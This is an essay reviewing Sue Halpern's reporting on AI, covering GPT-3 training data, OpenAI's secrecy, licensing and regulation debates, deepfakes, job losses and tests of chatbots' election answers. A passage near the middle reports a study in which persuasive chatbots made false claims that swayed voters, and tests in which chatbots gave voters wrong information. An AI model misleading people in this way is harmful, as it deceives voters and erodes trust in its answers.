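"What We Still Don't Know About How A.I. Is Trained" appeared in March 2023, the month OpenAI released GPT-4. The model gave Halpern a false description of her own novel. A system built to predict text can write a confident summary of a book it has learned very little about. An author would notice the errors at once, but a student might not. This one error doesn't show how often GPT-4 was wrong.

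In its technical report on GPT-4, OpenAI did not disclose the model's size or how it had assembled the training data, citing competition and safety. Halpern objected that this secrecy prevents outsiders from judging whether the system is biased or safe.

OpenAI had been far more open three years earlier. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, the company's paper on GPT-3, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) gave the model's size (175 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training) and listed five collections of text with the share of training that each supplied. They also disclosed a bug. They had tried to remove from the training data any text that also appeared in the tests used to grade the model, but the filter missed some of it, and training again would have cost too much. Readers therefore knew that a few of the scores might be inflated, and by how much the company thought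 they were.

Outsiders can still learn a good deal without the data, though. The face-analysis study that Halpern had described in 2021 was done entirely from the outside, by giving the companies' products photographs and counting the mistakes. Anyone with access to GPT-4 could test it for bias in the same way. They couldn't tell where a bias came from, or whether a good score meant only that the model had seen the questions before. So secrecy makes the judgment harder and less certain, but Halpern goes too far if she means that the judgment is impossible.

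OpenAI's safety argument deserves more weight than its commercial one. A full recipe for a powerful model helps everyone who wants to build one, including people who would leave out the safeguards. That justifies keeping the recipe from the public, but not from a regulator or an auditor sworn to confidentiality.

Halpern describes the workers in Kenya who labeled toxic text so that OpenAI could teach its software to recognize it. *Time* had revealed in January 2023 that they took home less than $2 an hour. Like the moderators in Manila she had written about in 2019, they read the worst material on the internet to keep it from reaching customers.

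### Forty-five terabytes or 570 gigabytes

In 2023, Halpern wrote in The New Yorker that OpenAI had trained GPT-3 on 45 terabytes of text. In an October 2021 essay for The New York Review of Books, she had put the figure at 570 gigabytes, about one-eightieth as much.

Both numbers come from the same sentence of the GPT-3 paper by Brown and colleagues. OpenAI downloaded 41 monthly portions of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, from 2016 to 2019, which came to 45 terabytes of compressed text. Much of the text was poor, so OpenAI kept the pages that most resembled collections it already considered good and removed near-duplicates. This left 570 gigabytes, or roughly 400 billion tokens, the words and pieces of words that a model processes.

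The 2021 figure is therefore much closer to the truth, and the 2023 figure describes the raw material, most of which OpenAI threw away. The 570 gigabytes still leave out the other four collections used in training: pages that people had linked to online, two sets of books, and English Wikipedia. The figure also overstates how much of Common Crawl OpenAI used, because the company drew more heavily on the sources it trusted. It trained GPT-3 on Wikipedia about 3.4 times over, but on less than half of the filtered web pages.

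| Collection | Times seen | Share of training | Size in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| English Wikipedia | 3.4 | 3% | 3 billion |
| WebText2 (linked pages) | 2.9 | 22% | 19 billion |
| Books1 | 1.9 | 8% | 12 billion |
| Common Crawl, filtered | 0.44 | 60% | 410 billion |
| Books2 | 0.43 | 8% | 55 billion |

OpenAI's researchers decided what good writing looked like and discarded nearly everything else before training GPT-3. Bias can get in through exactly that kind of choice, so describing it would have helped Halpern, but "forty-five terabytes" suggests that OpenAI used the whole internet. Her mistake can be corrected only because OpenAI published the figures for GPT-3. It didn't publish them for GPT-4, so nobody outside the company could have caught the same mistake about that model.

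### A license to build AI

On 16 May 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told a Senate subcommittee that the government should regulate his industry. He proposed an agency that would license the most capable models and could revoke the licenses of companies that broke the safety rules. Senators were anxious not to repeat their failure with Facebook. Gizmodo's *Congress Tries to Avoid a Repeat of Failing to Regulate Social Media* quotes Richard Blumenthal as saying, "Congress failed to meet the moment on social media." He said it now had an obligation to act on AI before the dangers became real.

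In "Congress Really Wants to Regulate A.I., but No One Seems to Know How", published on 20 May, Halpern compared Altman's testimony with Mark Zuckerberg's in 2018. Zuckerberg had also told Congress that he was open to regulation, but Halpern reported in 2019 that Facebook was lobbying against a bill he said he supported. Executives who ask for regulation get immediate credit for it, even if none is ever passed.

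She also saw how licenses could entrench OpenAI. A company with the best models, plenty of money and a staff of lawyers can afford to apply for one, but a newcomer may not be able to. If the agency then relies on the leading companies to tell it what is dangerous, those companies will help write the rules for their competitors. This is a form of regulatory capture, in which an industry gains control over the rules or officials meant to restrain it.

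Altman answered that the rules should apply only above a high threshold and leave small companies and researchers alone. That protects a start-up that wants to stay small but does much less for one trying to catch up with OpenAI, which is the kind of competition that matters here. Still, the same objection could be made to licensing drug companies or airlines, and few people conclude that anyone should be free to sell a drug. Halpern's point is a good reason to watch who designs a license, but it doesn't show that having no license would be better.

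The comparison with Zuckerberg soon looked stronger. In June 2023 *Time* reported that OpenAI had lobbied European officials to weaken parts of the EU's AI Act while Altman toured the world asking for regulation. Congress has still not set up a licensing agency.

### Did the headline excuse Congress?

That September FAIR, a group that monitors the American press, published *In AI Regulation Coverage, Media Let Lawmakers off the Hook* (Tveten, 2023). Tveten cited the headline of Halpern's article and an almost identical one from *Wired*. She argued that both suggest lawmakers would act if they understood the technology, thereby "excusing, rather than interrogating, regulatory inertia".

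Tveten has a point about expertise. A legislator deciding whether police should use software that predicts crime needs to know how it affects people more than how it works. The European Union's leaders weren't computer scientists either, and it was already moving ahead with a law. She also took up a comparison from *The New York Times*, which had noted that Congress needed more than fifty years to control railroad prices. A poor understanding of steam engines could hardly have caused that delay.

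Tveten's criticism fails against Halpern because it quotes only her article's headline. Halpern ends the article by reproaching Congress for missing its moment, and she treats Altman's offer with suspicion. Tveten found that suspicion missing from other reports, which presented meetings with executives as a sign of lawmakers' dedication. The criticism does apply to the headline, which is misleading on its own and is all that many people read.

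Tveten also discusses the legislators' own investments. *The New York Times* had reported in 2022 that 97 members of Congress owned stock in companies that their committees could affect. One was Don Beyer, a Virginia Democrat whom several newspapers had praised for taking evening classes in AI. He had bought and sold shares in Microsoft and Google's parent company while on a House subcommittee that investigates technology. Michael McCaul and Ro Khanna, who like Beyer belonged to the House's AI caucus, had far larger portfolios. Khanna's had at various times included nearly 900 companies.

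Owning shares gives legislators a motive but doesn't show that any of them changed a vote. Khanna had endorsed limits on trading by members of Congress, and someone who owns a little of 900 companies has no special reason to protect one of them. Still, the shares make ignorance a less convincing excuse and give legislators a reason to delay even without lobbying.

### The year of the chatbot

Halpern looked back on all this in "The Year A.I. Ate the Internet", published on 8 December 2023. She drew on her own experiments with chatbots, a habit that goes back to the memory book. The method gives readers a good sense of what a product is like to use, and it keeps her from depending on company demonstrations. But it can't establish how reliable the product is, and with AI the results go out of date within months.

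She also described the failed call for a pause in AI development. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, the nonprofit behind the 2015 letter that she had twice written about, asked laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Thousands of people signed, including Elon Musk, but no leading laboratory stopped. Musk started an AI company that year and released its chatbot, Grok, in November, and Google announced its Gemini models two days before Halpern's article came out. The letter was not enforceable, and a company that paused alone would have fallen behind.

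### Disinformation and plain mistakes

In the April 2023 interview with Goodman, Halpern said of AI, "My biggest concern is that it's going to be used for disinformation and misinformation". She was thinking of politics, and the fear was reasonable. In January 2024 a political consultant arranged for thousands of New Hampshire voters to get a phone call in which an imitation of Joe Biden's voice told them to skip the primary and save their votes for November. The call was a deepfake, a recording made by AI of something that never happened. Biden still won the primary.

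Most of the systematic tests since then have measured something else, which is how often chatbots are wrong when nobody is trying to deceive anyone. Before the Super Tuesday primaries of 2024, election officials and AI researchers tried out several and found them sending voters to polling places that didn't exist, as Fortune (2024) reported. More tests came before the 2026 midterms:

- Forum AI asked four chatbots more than 3,100 questions about the news. Nearly 36 percent of their answers about elections contained a factual error, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026).
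- Nix (2026), in *Voters Are Turning to AI for Election Help*, reported on a study that found nearly a third of voting answers incomplete or outdated.
- States United's *AI and Elections* found the answers of ChatGPT and Google's AI incomplete and inconsistent, although accuracy was improving.

McQue's NPR story *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (2026) has the most detailed results. The nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good commissioned a test of seven chatbots on voters' practical questions. In October, 13.9 percent of the answers were wrong or outdated, and 5.9 percent had errors that could lead someone to miss a deadline, turn up on the wrong day or skip a required step. Error rates depended more on the chatbot than on the question: Claude was wrong one time in three, Copilot one in four and ChatGPT one in ten. Bot Mutiny's summary of the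 story, *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026), mentions that Claude gave registration deadlines for a Michigan district that were later than the real ones.

Anthropic, which makes Claude, told McQue that some safeguards may have been switched off because part of the test used its developer interface. The nonprofit said it got similar results on the ordinary website. The drop from 36 percent to 14 is not evidence of progress, because the researchers asked different questions and counted different things as errors.

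Better information can fix many of these inaccuracies. In October 2026, according to OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026), the company connected ChatGPT to information on deadlines and polling places that the group Democracy Works compiles with state and local officials. This helps voters who ask honest questions, but it does nothing about people who set out to lie, who were Halpern's concern.

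The evidence on deliberate deception is mixed. In NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), reporters gave chatbots the kind of false stories that foreign governments spread, and the chatbots debunked them about three-quarters of the time. A researcher said that a teacher whose students did as well with a search engine "would be ecstatic". AI may therefore help people resist disinformation, a possibility Halpern didn't suggest in the interview.

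A study published in *Nature* in December 2025 comes closer to what she feared, since the researchers used chatbots to change people's minds. Short conversations moved potential voters in three countries toward the candidate they liked less, according to Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*. The chatbots that offered the most facts were the most persuasive, but they also tended to make false claims, which worked as well as the true ones. The participants had agreed to talk to a chatbot, and a campaign would first have to get voters to do that. But millions of voters now ask chatbots about elections on their own, so a company that wanted to influence a vote would already have their attention.

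## AI, money and government: her writing since 2024

In the last weeks of the 2024 presidential campaign, Halpern wrote about what technology investors hoped to get from the winner. Her essay *The Coming Tech Autocracy*, in The New York Review of Books of 7 November 2024, reviews four books. In *AI Needs You*, Verity Harding, a former head of public policy at Google DeepMind, examines how people settled earlier fights over new technologies. *Taming Silicon Valley*, by the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, is a call to action. *The Mind's Mirror*, by the MIT computer scientist Daniela Rus with Gregory Mone, is mostly optimistic about the future. For *Code Dependent*, the journalist Madhumita Murgia met people who label data for AI systems and people whose lives such systems have made worse.

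### What the investors wanted

Halpern starts with the Republican platform, which promised to defend cryptocurrency and repeal Joe Biden's executive order on AI. Ben Horowitz, a venture capitalist backing Trump, said Trump had written those passages himself. Horowitz and his partner Marc Andreessen call themselves the biggest crypto investors in the world, and their firm has AI funds worth billions. Halpern treats their support as a purchase, writing that "the return on investment promises to be substantial."

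In a November 2023 Ipsos poll, more than 70 percent of Americans, Democrats and Republicans alike, favored standards to test the safety of AI. In an earlier poll, 83 percent didn't trust companies to develop it responsibly. Halpern thinks Congress had not acted because of corporate money. Companies offer voluntary rules instead of binding ones, warn that regulation will kill innovation, and say China will win if America slows down.

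She also accuses them of regulatory capture, citing a *Politico* report that a group funded by Silicon Valley billionaires was paying more than a dozen AI fellows in Congress, federal agencies and think tanks. Here Halpern treats two rival camps as one. The funder, Open Philanthropy, was worried about catastrophic risks from AI and favored tighter control of powerful models, while Andreessen and Horowitz wanted fewer rules. Open Philanthropy's critics complained that licenses would shut out the leading companies' competitors, which was Halpern's own objection to Sam Altman's proposal in 2023.

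Her account of lobbying in Brussels has a similar flaw. The European Union took three years to pass its AI Act, and Altman threatened to pull OpenAI out of Europe over the draft. Halpern writes that technology companies spent more than €100 million in one year trying to make the rules voluntary. That figure appears to be the industry's entire Brussels lobbying budget, which covered every digital law, not just the AI Act. The campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory put that budget at €113 million in 2023.

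Some in the industry said that governments should wait to act until AI did meaningful harm. Halpern answers with Murgia's cases. Dutch police used an algorithm to identify children who might later commit crimes. An American health program used patients' past medical costs to estimate how much care they needed. Less money had been spent on Black patients, so they appeared healthier than they were and received less help. Halpern also repeats a complaint she first made in 2013, that people turned down by such systems usually can't challenge the decisions.

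She is less reliable on energy. The essay includes an estimate that training GPT-3 produced as much carbon as driving a car 435,000 miles. At the American average of about 400 grams a mile, that is roughly 174 metric tons, less than a third of the 552 tons that Patterson and colleagues had calculated in 2021. This figure is probably too low, whereas the one she chose for her previous essay was far too high. She also puts GPT-4's footprint at three hundred times GPT-3's, which can only be a guess because OpenAI had not disclosed the model's size or energy use.

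### Deepfakes and Section 230

Halpern was writing about the law's failure to protect people online well before the campaign. *Private Eyes*, in The New York Review of Books of 9 March 2023, covers *The Fight for Privacy* by the law professor Danielle Keats Citron and *Seek and Hide*, Amy Gajda's history of the right to privacy. According to its subheading, Americans have almost lost the ability to be "let alone", a phrase from the 1890 article by Warren and Brandeis. In 2024 Halpern referred readers back to the essay for more on pornography made or shared without consent. She calls Citron "everyone's teacher when it comes to digital privacy" on W. W. Norton's page for *The Fight for Privacy*.

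Citron explained to The Markup why victims get so little help. Forty-eight states make it a crime to share someone's intimate images without consent, but those laws often don't cover deepfake sex videos. Where a law applies, the offense is often a misdemeanor that prosecutors rarely pursue. Victims could sue, but most perpetrators have too little money to make a case worth a lawyer's time. The websites have money, but Section 230 protects them, Citron says in CyberScoop's *In her new book, Danielle Keats Citron makes the case*.

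Halpern suggested in 2024 that Section 230 might shield companies whose AI makes fake images. That is doubtful, because the 1996 law covers only information from "another information content provider", such as a fake video that a user uploads. A model that generates a picture has at least helped to create it. Ron Wyden and Chris Cox, who wrote Section 230, have said that it doesn't cover generative AI's output.

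Halpern reported that 98 percent of the deepfakes found online in 2023 were pornographic and that nearly all of those showed women. Thirteen states had laws against sexually explicit deepfakes, and no federal law prohibited making or viewing them unless they involved children.

Halpern had portrayed Congress as hardly able to pass anything against the industry's wishes, but on this subject it did, and sooner than she had given readers reason to expect. The Take It Down Act, which Trump signed in May 2025 after only two House members voted against it, makes it a federal crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including images made by AI. Since May 2026, platforms have also had to remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request. The act doesn't ban making or viewing the images, and it leaves Section 230 unchanged, so victims still can't easily sue the site.

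In another essay from 2023, "The Bull's-Eye on Your Thoughts", she extended her argument about privacy to the brain. Apple had patented earbud sensors that track brain waves, and a company called BrainCo had sold headsets to Chinese schools to monitor students' attention. In *When the Brain Becomes Data*, an interview about the essay, Halpern and Bowen also discuss language models. Halpern said that people were briefly outraged to learn that the models had trained on their posts and books, and then felt "a creeping resignation". Many authors didn't resign themselves, and in September 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a suit over pirated books, although the judge had already ruled that training on lawfully bought books was legal.

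### An agency, a treaty or a license

Marcus and Rus both want a federal agency for AI, similar to the Food and Drug Administration. Marcus had proposed one to the Senate at the hearing where Altman testified. His book also calls for paying people whose data trains a model, asking their consent first, and repealing Section 230. Halpern called the agency "a fine idea" but thought a Republican president committed to gutting the federal agencies would never create it.

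Halpern argued that a Democrat would struggle too, because of a Supreme Court decision in June 2024. The Court ended a rule, set by *Chevron* in 1984, that judges had to accept an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear law it administered. Judges now decide for themselves what the law means, and she expected conservative judges to use this freedom to weaken any new regulator.

She was partly right. But the Court also said that Congress may expressly give an agency discretion, which judges must respect within limits. A law that plainly let an agency test AI models and block their release would therefore be much safer from legal challenge than she implies. The agency would still be open to challenge on anything Congress hadn't foreseen, which could be a great deal with AI.

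Harding suggests an international body modelled on ICANN, the nongovernmental organization that coordinates internet addresses. Halpern notes that private companies own AI and that such a body couldn't enforce its rules. A website that leaves ICANN's address system becomes hard to find, but a company that ignored an AI body's advice would lose little. Marcus prefers something like the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors check that countries aren't diverting nuclear material to weapons, but he concedes that national rules have to come first.

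Halpern is most impressed by a plan by Chinmayi Sharma, a law professor at Fordham, to license AI engineers the way states license doctors. Engineers would need a degree from an accredited program and a license to do commercial work. Independent organizations would write a code of conduct and could suspend or expel anyone who broke it. Courts would judge an engineer's decisions by the customary standards of the profession, as they do in malpractice suits.

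The plan is attractive because an engineer whose boss wanted to release an unsafe model would have a personal reason to refuse. Halpern also says the plan bypasses the technology companies and needs no new government bureaucracy, but she is too hopeful here. Doctors get their licenses from state boards, which legislatures created, so someone in government would have to make the AI license mandatory and punish people who worked without one. The companies that employ most of the experts would also strongly influence what counts as customary. Hundreds of people may work on one model, so it would be much harder to blame an individual than it is after a botched operation. Halpern herself calls the plan "no more or less aspirational" than the others.

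### Tasks and jobs

Rus reassures readers that AI automates tasks and "does not automate jobs". Halpern replies, "This is a semantic feint: tasks are what jobs are made of." She cites Olivia Lipkin, a copywriter at a San Francisco start-up whose assignments dwindled after ChatGPT came out. Her managers began calling her "Olivia/ChatGPT" and then eliminated her job because the chatbot was cheaper.

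Economists reasonably reply that when a machine takes over part of a job, the work gets cheaper, and customers may buy so much more of it that employers still need the people. The economist James Bessen studied bank tellers as cash machines spread. The average American city branch needed about 20 tellers in 1988 and 13 in 2004, but branches had become cheaper to run, so banks opened more of them and the total number of tellers did not fall for years. It has fallen since, as customers moved to banking online. The distinction between tasks and jobs matters because an employer whose staff lose only some tasks to AI still has a choice. If AI does a quarter of the work in an office of four, the employer can dismiss one person or keep all four and sell a third more.

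Halpern also misreports her most important number. She writes that Goldman Sachs estimates AI will cause 300 million jobs worldwide to be "lost or degraded". In 2023, the bank's economists said that generative AI could expose work equivalent to 300 million full-time jobs to automation. They added that new occupations had historically made up for jobs lost to automation. Halpern's wording matches a *Forbes* headline from that spring, which presented the estimate of exposure as a forecast of harm.

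The bank's later figures show how large the difference is. In January 2026, according to Fortune (2026), its economists Joseph Briggs and Sarah Dong estimated that AI could automate 25 percent of American working hours but would displace only 6 to 7 percent of jobs over the whole period of adoption. The American Enterprise Institute, one of whose fellows Halpern criticizes in the essay, cited this analysis as a reason not to expect a job apocalypse. Later that year, the Miami Herald reported that Briggs put the share of workers displaced at 9 percent, or 15 million people, still far below the 25 percent of working hours that could be automated.

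Both effects in the economists' argument are already visible, and so far job losses exceed gains. AI replaced about 25,000 American jobs a month over the previous year, according to Goldman research covered in *AI is cutting 16,000 U.S. jobs a month* (Lichtenberg, 2026). It also created jobs by making some workers more productive, which reduced the net loss to about 16,000 a month. Goldman Sachs' *The Jobs AI Is Likely to Boost* (2026) calls this a "modest" drag that raised unemployment by a tenth of a percentage point.

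Lichtenberg reported in another article that two other Goldman economists had used forty years of data on individual workers and found that the harm to those displaced by technology could last for years. The economists also thought recent graduates might cope best, although the bank's other research had found that young workers bore most of the losses.

Halpern uses "degraded" both for jobs like Lipkin's, which shrank before it disappeared, and for work that harms the people who do it. At a facility in Kenya, Murgia met employees of a Meta subcontractor who spent their days watching suicides, child pornography and bodies dismembered in drone attacks to train software to reject such material. Some people in such jobs have had to sign agreements that free the technology companies of responsibility for their mental health and forbid the workers to discuss the work even with their families. The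 economists' estimates omit this harm because they count only jobs, and her discussion of it is the best part of her case about work.

### What governments have done since

Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. The order had required developers of the most powerful models to share their safety-test results with the government. Halpern had been right to take the platform's promise seriously, and she was also right about the investors' interest in politics. In August 2025 Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, helped launch a political fund with more than $100 million to support candidates who favored light regulation.

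But she went too far in writing that "public concern is no match for corporate dollars". In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove from a budget bill a measure that would have stopped states for years from enforcing their own AI laws. Large technology companies and their investors had wanted the measure. The administration kept looking for other ways to override the states, and by March 2026, according to Dispatches' *AI and Its Discontents*, Trump was combining that aim with gestures toward child safety and lower electricity bills ahead of the midterms. The magazine is hostile to Trump, but its explanation that he had noticed voters were unhappy is plausible.

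Congress has not created the agency that Marcus and Rus wanted. In September 2025 Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced a bill that would make developers submit their most advanced systems to a testing program in the Department of Energy, but Congress has not passed it. Halpern noted in 2024 that more than 120 AI bills were before Congress and predicted that most would fail. She was right, though the prediction was a safe one. Her stronger claim, that a Republican president bent on gutting the federal agencies would never create one for AI, will remain untested until Congress sends Trump a bill to create one.

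Europe will be the best test of her argument. She called the EU's AI Act the most comprehensive law of its kind. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has had the power to evaluate general-purpose models and restrict their sale. *The Next Web* reported that it can also fine their makers up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. If the Commission fines a large company and the company complies, governments have more power over the industry than Halpern feared.

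The essay's darkest claim is that Trump's technology backers seem to want "a post-democracy world" in which they decide what is best for everyone else. Her evidence is thin. She cites a manifesto by Andreessen and a post shared by Elon Musk that called for a republic run by "high status males". Evidence about two men doesn't establish a common goal among investors, most of whom would probably settle for low taxes and few rules. Her more modest warning, that the companies could gain so much money and power that governments can no longer restrain them, doesn't depend on anyone's secret motives.

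### After The New Yorker

Halpern left The New Yorker's staff sometime before the summer of 2025. Her November 2024 author note in The New York Review doesn't mention the magazine. A biography from her publisher, updated on BookBrowse on 24 June 2025, calls her "a former New Yorker staff writer". So does *Sue Halpern & Summer Hours at the Robbers Library*, The Writing Table's notice for a podcast interview a week later, though it also wrongly calls her a Pulitzer Prize winner. Another show introduced her that June as someone who "writes for the New Yorker", according to Ivy.fm's *Podcast appearances and mentions of sue halpern*. She may still have been contributing, or the show may have used an old biography. No public statement has turned up giving the date of her departure or a reason for it.

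Her novel *What We Leave Behind* came out that month. She told The Nerd Daily in a Q&A that it grew out of her reading about twins separated at birth. The novel is about how much upbringing and genes each shape people. Melody, a high school student, refuses to look for her birth parents after her adoptive mother dies in an accident, but commercial DNA testing makes it hard to avoid learning who they are. In a parallel story, Candace, who runs human resources at a technology company, has avoided attachments since her parents' miserable marriage.

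Reviewers disagreed about whether the two stories belong together. Jim Schley, in the Vermont weekly *Seven Days*, enjoyed both and found Halpern's best writing in the chapters about Candace's empty corporate job, but thought the connection between the stories "more incidental than profound". *Publishers Weekly* found the novel "lukewarm". *Booklist*'s review of *What We Leave Behind*, excerpted on BookBrowse, was more favorable, praising the characters and their complicated families.

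Halpern was still a scholar-in-residence at Middlebury in August 2025, when the public radio station WAMC broadcast an interview with her about the book. *The Coming Tech Autocracy* is her latest known statement on AI, as no article or interview by her on the subject from 2025 or 2026 has turned up. She told The Nerd Daily that she adored *Careless People*, Sarah Wynn-Williams's attack on the leaders of Facebook. When asked what she would write next, she said it was "a mystery."
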